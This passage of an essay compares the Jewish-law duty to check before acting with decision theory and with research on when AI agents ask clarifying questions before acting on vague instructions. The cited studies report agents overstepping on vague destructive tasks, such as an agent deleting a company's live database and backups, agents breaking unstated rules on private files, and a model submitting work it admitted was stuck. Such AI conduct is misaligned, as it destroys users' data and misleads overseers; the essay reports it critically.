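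The theorem also assumes that the check is free. When it isn't, Pettigrew simply subtracts the cost, as in the chicken example. One should also compare the check with other uses of the time, even trivial ones.

Checking must not spoil the thing being checked. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it still works. Similarly, nobody can open an egg to look for blood and then boil it in its shell.

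Good also assumed that people respond sensibly to what they learn. In the example, when only 1% of slaughterers are incompetent, a customer who gave up the chicken after every failed test would lose 0.35 on average by asking. Halakha often tells people how to respond. Once a slaughterer has failed the test, his customer can't decide that he is probably fine anyway. Such a rule can make even a free check harmful when errors are very rare and the check is unreliable.

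People can also misread a true answer if they ignore how the speaker chose it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner says "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet on teal wins 3 units or loses 2, so it loses a third of a unit on average. But a listener who takes both answers at face value will think teal has a 50% chance after either one, and so will always take the bet.

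The assumption of Good's theorem most relevant to Jewish law is that knowing the answer doesn't change what the options are worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They could read a plot summary of the novel first, but that would spoil it. One reader of Schwarz's post replied that reading a novel after learning the ending is a different act, which may answer the counterexample but doesn't give anyone a reason to read the summary.

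Several of the cases in which rabbis advised against checking are like the novel. If Rabbi Frank's slaughterer had found a defect, the owner would still have eaten the meat, and the sin would have been worse. In Maimonides' view, an investigation that found the forgotten flaw in a family's ancestry would make a fit family unfit.

Skyrms describes a stranger exception, which arises in a theory that values an act partly as a sign of how things already are. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. Followers of the theory take only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. They would refuse a free look inside before choosing, because they know that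 whatever they saw, they would then take both boxes, which would be a sign that the closed box was empty. A tenant doesn't have this problem, because no landlord decides whether to search by predicting whether the tenant will ask.

### When cautious people prefer not to know

Good assumed that people judge a gamble by its average result. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to give the worst outcomes extra weight, and people who do this may have good reason to refuse free evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, illustrate this with a hundred-ticket lottery in which a person holds one ticket, doesn't know its number and has to choose between two sets of prizes.

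| Choice | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The risky option pays $1,090 on average. On Buchak's theory, a cautious person values it by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted at less than its probability. Here the weight is the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The risky option is then worth $0 + 0.99² × $1,000 + 0.10² × $1,000, or about $990, so this person prefers the safe $1,000.

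Now someone offers to reveal whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky option has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $2,000. The cautious person values that chance at about $1,653 and would switch to the risky option. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the offer therefore gives the same prizes as taking the risky option, which this person has already rejected, so they would pay almost $10 not to find out.

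Campbell-Moore and Salow note that looking would do no harm if the person could resolve to keep the safe option whatever they learned. But it wouldn't do any good either, since they would be ignoring the answer.

Buchak (2010) held in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that in such cases people's practical goals can conflict with their goal of knowing the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow go further and argue that, if such caution is rational, even someone who only wants accurate beliefs can be right to avoid evidence. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion or reject the caution. Risk-weighted expected utility theory remains controversial, but philosophers are still developing it, most recently Easwaran (2026) in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

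In *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, Buchak gives three conditions for acting without seeking more evidence. Her example is telling a friend a secret without first asking a third party whether the friend gossips. The person must already be confident in the friend. Waiting must have a significant downside, or the person must be cautious in the way just described. And a bad report must be inconclusive, so that it might well scare the person away from a friend who would have kept the secret.

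The tenant probably can't use this argument to avoid asking the landlord. A landlord who says he didn't search is unlikely to be wrong, so his answer would not be inconclusive in Buchak's sense.

Caution can also make a check more valuable. At a 10% rate of incompetence, a customer who weighted losses as the lottery player does would pay about 10.5 for the fallible check, nearly twice its value on average. The check mostly prevents the outcome this customer dreads, whereas the information about the ticket would tempt the player to give up a guaranteed prize.

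People who lack exact probabilities can also find free evidence unwelcome. Pettigrew gives the example of an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer the bet whose odds they know. Someone with both preferences would, in one of the two choices, pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows more generally that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for handling them.

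Many halakhic doubts involve unknown probabilities. The share of non-kosher butchers in a town can be found by counting, but a traveller may have no idea how many of the local slaughterers are incompetent. That would be an odd reason to refuse to question a slaughterer, though. He might turn out to be competent, and if he isn't, the traveller will be glad to know.

### Rarity, effort and stakes in Jewish law

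Rarity, effort and stakes affect the duty to check in both halakha and decision theory. The formula can also explain the Ri's surprising argument that higher stakes can weaken the duty to ask, by making the other person more careful. If the harm doubles to 200 but the chance of error falls from 10% to 1%, a perfect check is worth 1.8 instead of 8.

Unlike the formula, halakha sorts cases into classes in advance. People must open dates, for example, but needn't open cucumbers. Rashba did not let a person stop after finding some of the beans clean, but someone using the formula could stop as soon as checking the next bean was no longer worth the trouble.

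The formula also doesn't support a single percentage above which people must check. With the numbers used here, the threshold is 10% for a perfect check that costs 8 and 5% for one that costs 4. Washing a lettuce leaf by leaf takes much more work than cutting open a date, so the lettuce should have the higher threshold.

But fixed classes have advantages. Most cooks don't know how often each vegetable has insects, and finding out would take time. If a host follows the same rules as the guests, they can eat in the host's home without asking how the host estimated the risks. Hunger can also bias a person's judgment about whether food needs checking.

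Halakha also treats some failures to check as wrong in themselves. The Ramban, for example, forbids meat whose owner threw the lung away on purpose. If only the expected loss from eating the meat mattered, it would make no difference how the lung was lost.

The ban makes more sense as a deterrent. If relying on the majority leaves a person blameless, as Rabbi Meir Simcha held, a man who cared only about avoiding blame would lose nothing by eating uninspected meat. If 10% of animals were defective and he inspected them, he would lose his dinner one time in ten, an average loss of 2, and gain nothing. He would therefore have a reason to throw the lung away, unless doing so meant losing the meat as well.

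### Mathematical studies of Talmudic reasoning

Mathematical studies of the rabbis' reasoning have mostly examined how the rabbis decided cases using the evidence they had. Gabbay and Koppel propose a single principle to explain the rabbis' methods for resolving uncertainty, both when the facts are unclear and when the facts are clear but the law is disputed. *Probabilistic Foundations of Rabbinic Methods for Resolving Uncertainty* (2017) compares rabbinic principles with later ideas about what statements of probability mean. Neither article's abstract mentions a duty to find out more before deciding.

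Rabinovitch argues that the rabbis had rules for adding, multiplying and comparing probabilities. For him, the essential question was "how convincing are the available data", which is a different question from whether to collect more.

In some of Rabinovitch's examples, the stakes affect the decision. The rabbis considered idolatry so serious that a single forbidden object among ten thousand made all of them forbidden. At those odds, giving up an object at a loss of 20 makes sense only if using the forbidden one would be a loss of more than 200,000.

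In a related case, an idol's ring gets mixed up with ninety-nine others, and the hundred rings are then divided into groups of forty and sixty. If rings from the group of sixty later fall among other rings, those other rings become forbidden too, but rings from the group of forty don't make others forbidden. Rabinovitch tries to derive the number forty from the rule about ten thousand. The calculation puts the cut-off at 39, and Rabinovitch has to raise it by one to match the Talmud, so the derivation looks fitted to the answer.

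Checking comes up only in Rabinovitch's discussion of samples. Someone who buys bundles of tefillin from an uncertified seller must check three from each bundle, either two for the arm and one for the head or the reverse. The Babylonian Talmud requires a separate sample from each bundle because each has a different maker, while the Jerusalem Talmud leaves open whether one sample is enough for all of them. Three good tefillin are decent evidence that the maker doesn't spoil half his work, since a maker who did would pass only one time in eight. But a maker who spoils one in ten would pass 73% of the time. The buyer has to check because nothing is known about the makers, so the rule doesn't settle whether someone who can already rely on a majority or a presumption must check.

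## How often AI systems ask or check when they should

Suppose an employee tells an AI system to delete "the old branch" of a software project that has three old branches. The system could ask which one the employee means, look for clues in the project's files, or delete the most likely one. In the last case it is acting on a default, like a tenant who moves in without asking the landlord about leaven.

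Most of the evidence concerns agents, which are language models, such as Claude or GPT, that can use tools to do things like search files or run commands. A program called a harness connects the model to its tools. Researchers usually start with a task that agents can do, remove a detail from its description, and let the agent question a simulated user. The simulated user is normally another language model that has the full description.

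To do well, an agent has to notice that something is missing, ask a question that would settle it, and use the answer.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to respond to the same questions, they nearly always gave an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

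The models may have been worse at recognising ambiguity than the paper's title suggests. Most of them labelled many clear questions as ambiguous too, and a model that labelled every question as ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. The scores are out of date, since the newest models tested were of the GPT-4.1 generation.

A better test of whether a system notices missing information includes tasks where nothing is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 reports of real software problems and used a language model to write vaguer summaries of them. Each agent received either the full report or the summary, with instructions that varied in how strongly they encouraged questions. These models are also old, but the pattern in their results is still informative.

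| Model | Told it may ask: failed to ask about a summary | Told it may ask: asked about a full report | Told asking is critical: failed to ask about a summary | Told asking is critical: asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

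Stronger encouragement made Llama ask questions for 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full reports, so whether it asked depended very little on whether anything was missing. Qwen never asked. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts.

### Choosing the question

An early test, *QuestBench* (2025), used problems that lacked exactly one fact and scored models on whether they picked the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model at the time, picked the right question in over 90% of the school mathematics problems, but in only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems.

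Agents doing real work don't know how many facts are missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" meant. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked. It got the answer if it asked about a hidden fact, and the reply "irrelevant question" if it asked about anything else. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

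| Model and type of task | Passed with all facts given | Passed when it had to ask | Hidden facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
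| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The pass rates understate how good the models were at asking, because an agent had to find every hidden fact to pass. An agent that found each of four facts 60% of the time, independently, would find all four in only 13% of attempts and would have a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude's result on databases.

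Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that agents almost never passed by guessing, so their results show what happens when the default is wrong, but not how often it is wrong.

GPT-5.4 asked about only a quarter of the facts it needed, and being able to ask barely changed how it failed. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

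### Using the answer

When agents do ask, the answers usually help a lot. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long office, programming and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all of the original tool-use tasks, but only 47% of the incomplete ones. When it could ask a simulated user, it solved 78% of them. On incomplete programming tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, about the same as on the complete tasks.

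Older models got less out of the answers. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, but Llama reached only 54% of its own, partly because it asked vague questions, such as whether there were "any existing workarounds". Qwen 3 Coder asked good questions but sometimes didn't use the replies. It would ask which files needed changing, get the answer, and then search the whole project for them again.

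### Looking the fact up

Questions take up the user's time, so an agent should first find what it can on its own. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiment, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen roughly six, but they got nearly the same amount of information because some of Qwen's questions were about things it could have read in the code.

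Looking around also helps an agent discover what to ask. For example, it can't ask which of seven rating columns to use until it has seen the columns. When Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask its questions from the task description alone, without access to the database, the share of hidden facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

But an agent can find something that looks like an answer and stop looking. When Su and Cardie gave models relevant Wikipedia passages along with the ambiguous questions, the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages could show who played Annie in 1982, but not which Annie the user had in mind.

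*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. It tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six incomplete ones. When the instructions left it unclear which data or source to use, agents processed about 60% more text than on the complete tasks, probably because they searched through the candidates. Their success rate still fell from 77% to between 19% and 28%.

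Search agents do not seem to get better at asking users for clarification as they get better at searching. *InteractComp* (2025) tested agents on 210 questions that they could answer only by asking the user to clarify. Over 15 months, agents became seven times better at ordinary searches but no better at these questions.

### When a wrong guess does damage

A sensible agent would ask more often when a mistake would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 kinds of routine maintenance work on software systems, such as deleting old branches or undoing a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a small test area or a shared live system.

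Agents often guessed wrong when the instruction described the target vaguely. When it named the target exactly, agents that acted chose something they shouldn't have 10% of the time. With phrases like "the old one", this rose to 75%. Agents were a little more cautious when the target was unclear, acting in 71% of runs with clear targets but still in 60% of those with the vaguest ones.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that danger doesn't prompt agents to ask questions because it doesn't point to a missing fact. That may explain the agents' behavior, but it doesn't justify it. If three branches match "the old one", the agent doesn't know which is meant, whatever the possible damage, and the danger is a reason to find out.

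The paper also describes a reported case from 2026 in which an agent working for PocketOS was supposed to change only a test system but deleted the company's live database and the backups.

The experiment has limits. The researchers switched off the usual requirement for a person to approve each action, and most of the models were small and cheap. The 56–68% rate of overstepping in their abstract counts only runs in which the agent acted. Agents overstepped in 27–46% of all runs.

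How often agents asked depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4 asked in under 2% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the harness. The harness made a larger difference for a small OpenAI model, which asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 11% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking the user a more obvious option. Huang and colleagues found that the harness mattered more than the model. Agents asked in 27% of incomplete tasks in one harness and in 9–11% in the other three.

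Agents do especially badly with limits that nobody mentions. In one set of tasks, Huang and colleagues removed the rules about what the agent was allowed to do or read. The agents finished as often as before, but every agent that finished broke at least one of the missing rules. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate from 0% to only about 3%, because the agents rarely asked any.

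It is hard to blame an agent for breaking a rule it never saw. The Shach did not expect people to search a barrel of fish when nothing suggested a problem, and some of these agents also had no sign of one. But some of the rules protected files containing passwords or other private information, and a careful employee might ask before opening those even if nobody had forbidden it.

### Why models guess

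Developers train language models partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly. If raters judge each reply separately, a clarifying question scores badly because it doesn't yet give the user an answer. Its benefit comes later, when the model gives a better answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to training that mainly teaches models to answer, not to decide when they need to ask. Su and Cardie add that models learn not to express doubt if doing so earns no reward.

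Standard tests of ability encourage guessing too. Trinh and colleagues point out that most give complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that asks.

None of these papers tests the explanation directly. One direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that raters would see a single reply for one copy and the whole conversation for the other. The best evidence for the explanation is that models ask better questions when researchers reward them for doing so.

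### Training models to ask

One alternative is to judge an assistant over several exchanges. In the user study for *CollabLLM* (2025), people rated a writing assistant on their three most recent exchanges with it. On the rating form, low scores meant that the assistant needed "repeated clarifications", and higher scores meant that its follow-up questions moved the document forward.

Trinh and colleagues built a reward of this kind for agents that have to find hidden facts. The agent works through a whole task and receives 0.3 points for each question about a hidden fact. It loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or that repeats one already answered. At the end, it also receives points equal to the share of hidden facts it found. Suppose a task has four hidden facts, and the agent asks about three of them and then asks two irrelevant questions. It gets 0.9 for the first three questions,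 loses 0.2 for the other two, and receives 0.75 at the end. Its total is 1.45, compared with 0 for an agent that asks nothing.

With four hidden facts, finding one earns the agent 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, or 0.55 in total, while a wasted question loses it 0.1. The agent therefore gains on average from any question with more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new fact. This threshold is the same for a trivial detail as for one that could destroy a database, and it doesn't depend on how busy the user is.

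The researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen3 32B, separately on database and programming tasks, using 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing in each field. After training, it found more of the hidden facts, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more tasks in both fields. Training only on databases also made the model better at asking about programming, and vice versa. That suggests it had learned something general about noticing missing information, though 30 tasks is a small test.

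*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions by rewarding each question for what the user's reply reveals. A second, unchanging model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is the difference between the logarithms of those probabilities. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is about 1.4. If it raises it from 80% to 90%, the reward is about 0.12, and if it changes nothing, the reward is zero. A separate reward or penalty at the end teaches the model when to ask, based on whether the original request was ambiguous. The method needs training examples in which someone has already recorded the right answer and labelled the ambiguous requests.

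Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked about 86% of the vague instructions in its test. It decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear instructions, so it was not asking about everything.

### Choosing questions by their value

An agent can also apply the value-of-information calculation to each question it might ask. It assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, and asks only if it expects the answer to improve its choice enough to justify bothering the user.

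This is different from asking whatever would reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose an agent is booking a flight. The user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong one would be a loss of 2. The agent is 90% sure which of two dates the user means, and the wrong date would be a loss of 100. Asking about the seat would remove about twice as much uncertainty, measured as entropy. But it would reduce the expected loss by only 1, while asking about the date would reduce it by 10. If the time and annoyance of each question amount to a loss of 3 for the user, the agent should ask about the date and pick a seat itself.

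*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two methods agree if asking questions carries no penalty and the agent gets credit only for knowing what the user wants, not for doing it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared the value calculation with simpler rules, such as asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. They tested both on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The calculation did at least as well as the best of the simpler rules, even though the researchers had tuned those rules by hand for each task.

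The calculation depends on the accuracy of the agent's probabilities. An agent that assigns 99.9% probability to the wrong date will value the question at 0.1 and book the flight without asking. The method therefore helps mainly when the agent's probabilities already reflect its lack of information.

### Too many questions

Telling a model to ask more can easily make it ask too much. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous requests, with a simulated user who had particular preferences. For example, a user who mentioned senior employees might mean senior by age, rank or length of service. The table shows the results for factual questions. A "clean" conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

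| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Average length in turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Ask if anything is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Detailed advice on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 39% |

The simple instruction to ask prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it made conversations more than twice as long and slightly lowered the share of correct answers. The detailed advice, developed from 600 earlier conversations, produced the most clean conversations but prevented far fewer wrong assumptions. Which is better depends on how much a wrong assumption matters. Repeated questions are probably worse than a wrong assumption for someone settling a trivia question, but not for someone deleting files.

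Results also depend on the task. When the model had to draw charts from data, the same simple instruction led to hardly any repeated questions and raised the share of clean conversations from 20% to 30%.

Extra questions also bring less and less benefit. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy its user was and measured how many task steps it completed.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked in 300 runs | Gain in steps completed, in percentage points |
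|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting there waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3. Sonnet also chose sensibly which questions to drop. It asked about one question per run when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, but only about one every five runs when it could infer the detail and the user was busy.

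Other models were less selective. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of the tool-use runs, although one in five of those tasks lacked only details that agents could reliably infer. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, never asked anything in the programming tasks. Needless questions can waste the user's time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions in programming tasks, notes that irrelevant answers also clutter the material the agent is working from, which can cancel out whatever it learns.

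### Agents and people in practice

In ordinary use, people can interrupt an agent or correct it afterwards, and many requests are clear enough to act on without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

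Anthropic also sorted Claude's reasons for stopping. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to request diagnostic information or test results (21%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13% of cases, and to ask for approval before acting in 11%.

These figures don't show how often Claude should have asked. A low share of questions about vague requests could mean that most requests were clear or that Claude missed the vague ones. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that Claude did the sorting rather than a person.

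Claude Code also asks permission before each action unless the user turns this off. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic also found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so they may have been watching the work instead of approving each step.

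Even a good question can have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated at the start.

The people who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking each recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations without changes, compared with 61%, which makes sense because the recommendations they received took account of their preferences. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%.

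Most of that increase came from mistakes on the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the recommendations with such a mistake, compared with 43% of those with a mistake on another topic. The lower rate is close to that of people who had answered no questions. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether users wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

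## What the halakhic rule suggests for AI systems

Developers already give their models written guidance on when to ask a question and when to proceed. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long autonomous tasks, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the wait, such as sending a question and carrying on with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

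OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company rewrote on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they have to understand what people intend even when their instructions don't cover the situation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) went through the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If GPT expects that people might not endorse their own request on reflection, it should check with them, asking for clarification as needed or offering a safer alternative. One of OpenAI's examples is an angry email that the sender may regret. GPT can point this out, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

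OpenAI also has rules about side effects, such as losing files that the user wanted to keep. These used to be "root" rules, which neither users nor developers can override, but OpenAI has moved them to the user level, so a user can explicitly switch them off. Mowshowitz was sad about this, but reports Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A related root rule requires GPT to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

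*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers the February 2025 version, lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as a guideline, the weakest kind of default. In the April version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. In both that version and the October one (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI advised working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, puts more weight on independence, recommending that agents fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects.

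The two companies differ mainly in what they think should prompt a question. Anthropic's clearest reason for pausing is that an action would destroy something, while OpenAI's is that the person might not want it. Both reasons lead to the same advice when an order to delete something is vague, but they may lead to different advice when the order is clear. If a user tells the model to empty a particular folder, then under Anthropic's guidance the model still has a reason to confirm. Under OpenAI's, it seems to have one only if the user might regret the request or has overlooked a side effect. Neither company names an error rate above which a model has to ask. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

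Models also do not always follow their developers' published guidelines. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used language models to grade the responses. It found consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behavior.

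Writers on halakha and AI have mostly addressed questions other than the duty to check. Nevins (2019) applies halakhic concepts to machine ethics and asks whether machines are changing from tools into something like ethical agents. The blogger Elder of Ziyon (2025) built a chatbot to imitate Jewish ethical reasoning. Raskin, in *AI Paskening Halacha*, thinks people cannot rely on AI for rulings, partly because a rabbi has to know the circumstances of the person asking and AI is poor at assessing them. This is related to checking, but it concerns who may give rulings. A search found no author who applies the duty to check to AI agents, so the comparison that follows is new, and no rabbi has approved it.

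### Two folders of old backups

Suppose the owner of a small company tells an AI agent to "delete the old backups", and the agent finds two folders that fit. One contains copies of the company's database from 2024, and the other contains copies of a server the company stopped using last spring. The owner could mean either folder or both.

If those three meanings are equally likely, deleting both folders destroys something the owner wants two times in three. Deleting only the 2024 folder does so one time in three, and leaving both alone never does. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI wants GPT to cover all the possibilities if a question is ambiguous. That works for "Who played Annie?", where the only drawback is a longer answer, but covering all the possible meanings of this request would mean deleting both folders.

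If the owner is in the chat, the case resembles that of the landlord who lives a street away, and most of the authorities would say to ask. If the owner is asleep, it is more like that of the landlord who has gone abroad. But the tenant had a deadline because Passover was about to start, while old backups can usually stay on a disk for another night. So the agent can leave a question and do something else, much as the Shach's slaughterer could inspect the lung before covering the blood.

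The agent also shouldn't delay the deletion until the owner has logged off and then use the owner's absence as an excuse for not checking. Halakha doesn't let people deliberately make themselves unable to check, and developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

When the owner is away, someone else may know the answer. The Ri let a tenant rely on a child's word about the search, so a colleague's word may be good enough for the agent. But a text file in the folder that reads "safe to delete" is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who wanted to damage the company could have put it there. Manipulation by third parties is one of the three sources of risk in OpenAI's new list.

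Asking the landlord was easier for the tenant than searching the house, but an AI agent can usually investigate more easily than it can ask. In a few seconds it can list the dates of the files and find out whether any program still uses either folder. If a nightly job added a file to the server folder yesterday, the folder probably isn't "old" in the sense the owner meant.

An agent that looks first can also ask a better question. If it asks "Which backups do you mean?", the owner has to look through the folders. The owner can answer in a few seconds if the agent asks, "Nothing has used the 2024 folder for a year, but a program read the server folder on Monday. Shall I delete only the 2024 one?" But the agent can't learn from the files what the owner meant. If both folders have been idle since the spring, more looking won't help, and the agent has to ask.

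Leaving the folders alone preserves the present state and deleting them changes it, which on Shneur Zalman's distinction is a reason to check before deleting. The reason is stronger than usual when the folders are backups. *Build the Undo First* (Safahi, 2026) places everything an agent can do on a line between fully reversible and permanent. A deleted record falls somewhere in the middle if it still exists in a backup. Deleting that backup makes the earlier deletion permanent, along with any other mistake the backup could have repaired.

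Sometimes the agent can choose an action it can undo, such as moving a folder to a holding area for thirty days instead of erasing it. This doesn't help if the owner wants to free up space and the holding area is on the same disk. Keeping the folders can also be a mistake, for example if the company has promised its customers that it will erase their records by Friday.

Before the agent looks, deleting the 2024 folder has a one in three chance of destroying something the owner wants. That is above every threshold that authorities have proposed for checking food, except the usual reading of the Rivash, which is about 49%. If the agent can reasonably put the chance at 3% after looking, the risk is below the 4% threshold that Din Online attributes to Elyashiv, and only the strictest certifiers would insist on a check.

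A fixed percentage is a poor guide here. Suppose the owner would need 40 hours to rebuild what a permanent deletion destroyed, but ten minutes to restore a folder from the holding area. The table shows the average loss, in minutes of the owner's time, from acting on the 2024 folder without asking.

| Chance of destroying something the owner wants | Permanent deletion | Recoverable for thirty days |
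|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3, before looking | 800 | 3.3 |
| 3%, after looking | 72 | 0.3 |

If a question takes two minutes of the owner's time, it is worth asking in every case but the last. The agent should ask before a permanent deletion unless the chance of error is below about 1 in 1,200, but it can make a recoverable deletion without asking if the chance is no more than 20%. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds are so far apart that quite different numbers would still leave a gap between them.

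Asking takes two minutes only if the owner is awake. If the owner is asleep and the disk will fill up within an hour, waiting for an answer could take down the company's website. The agent is then more like the Chatam Sofer's widow, who did not have to make a costly inquiry. Even so, it should first look for something safer to remove, or copy one of the folders somewhere else.

One clear answer from the owner should be enough. The agent could still worry that the owner misremembered, or that a colleague has since saved something important in the folder, but no number of questions would get rid of that worry. It is like the worry that a weasel has dragged leaven into a house that was already searched. But if the agent sees a new file appear in the folder after the owner's reply, it should ask again, because that is more like seeing a mouse enter the house with bread in its mouth.

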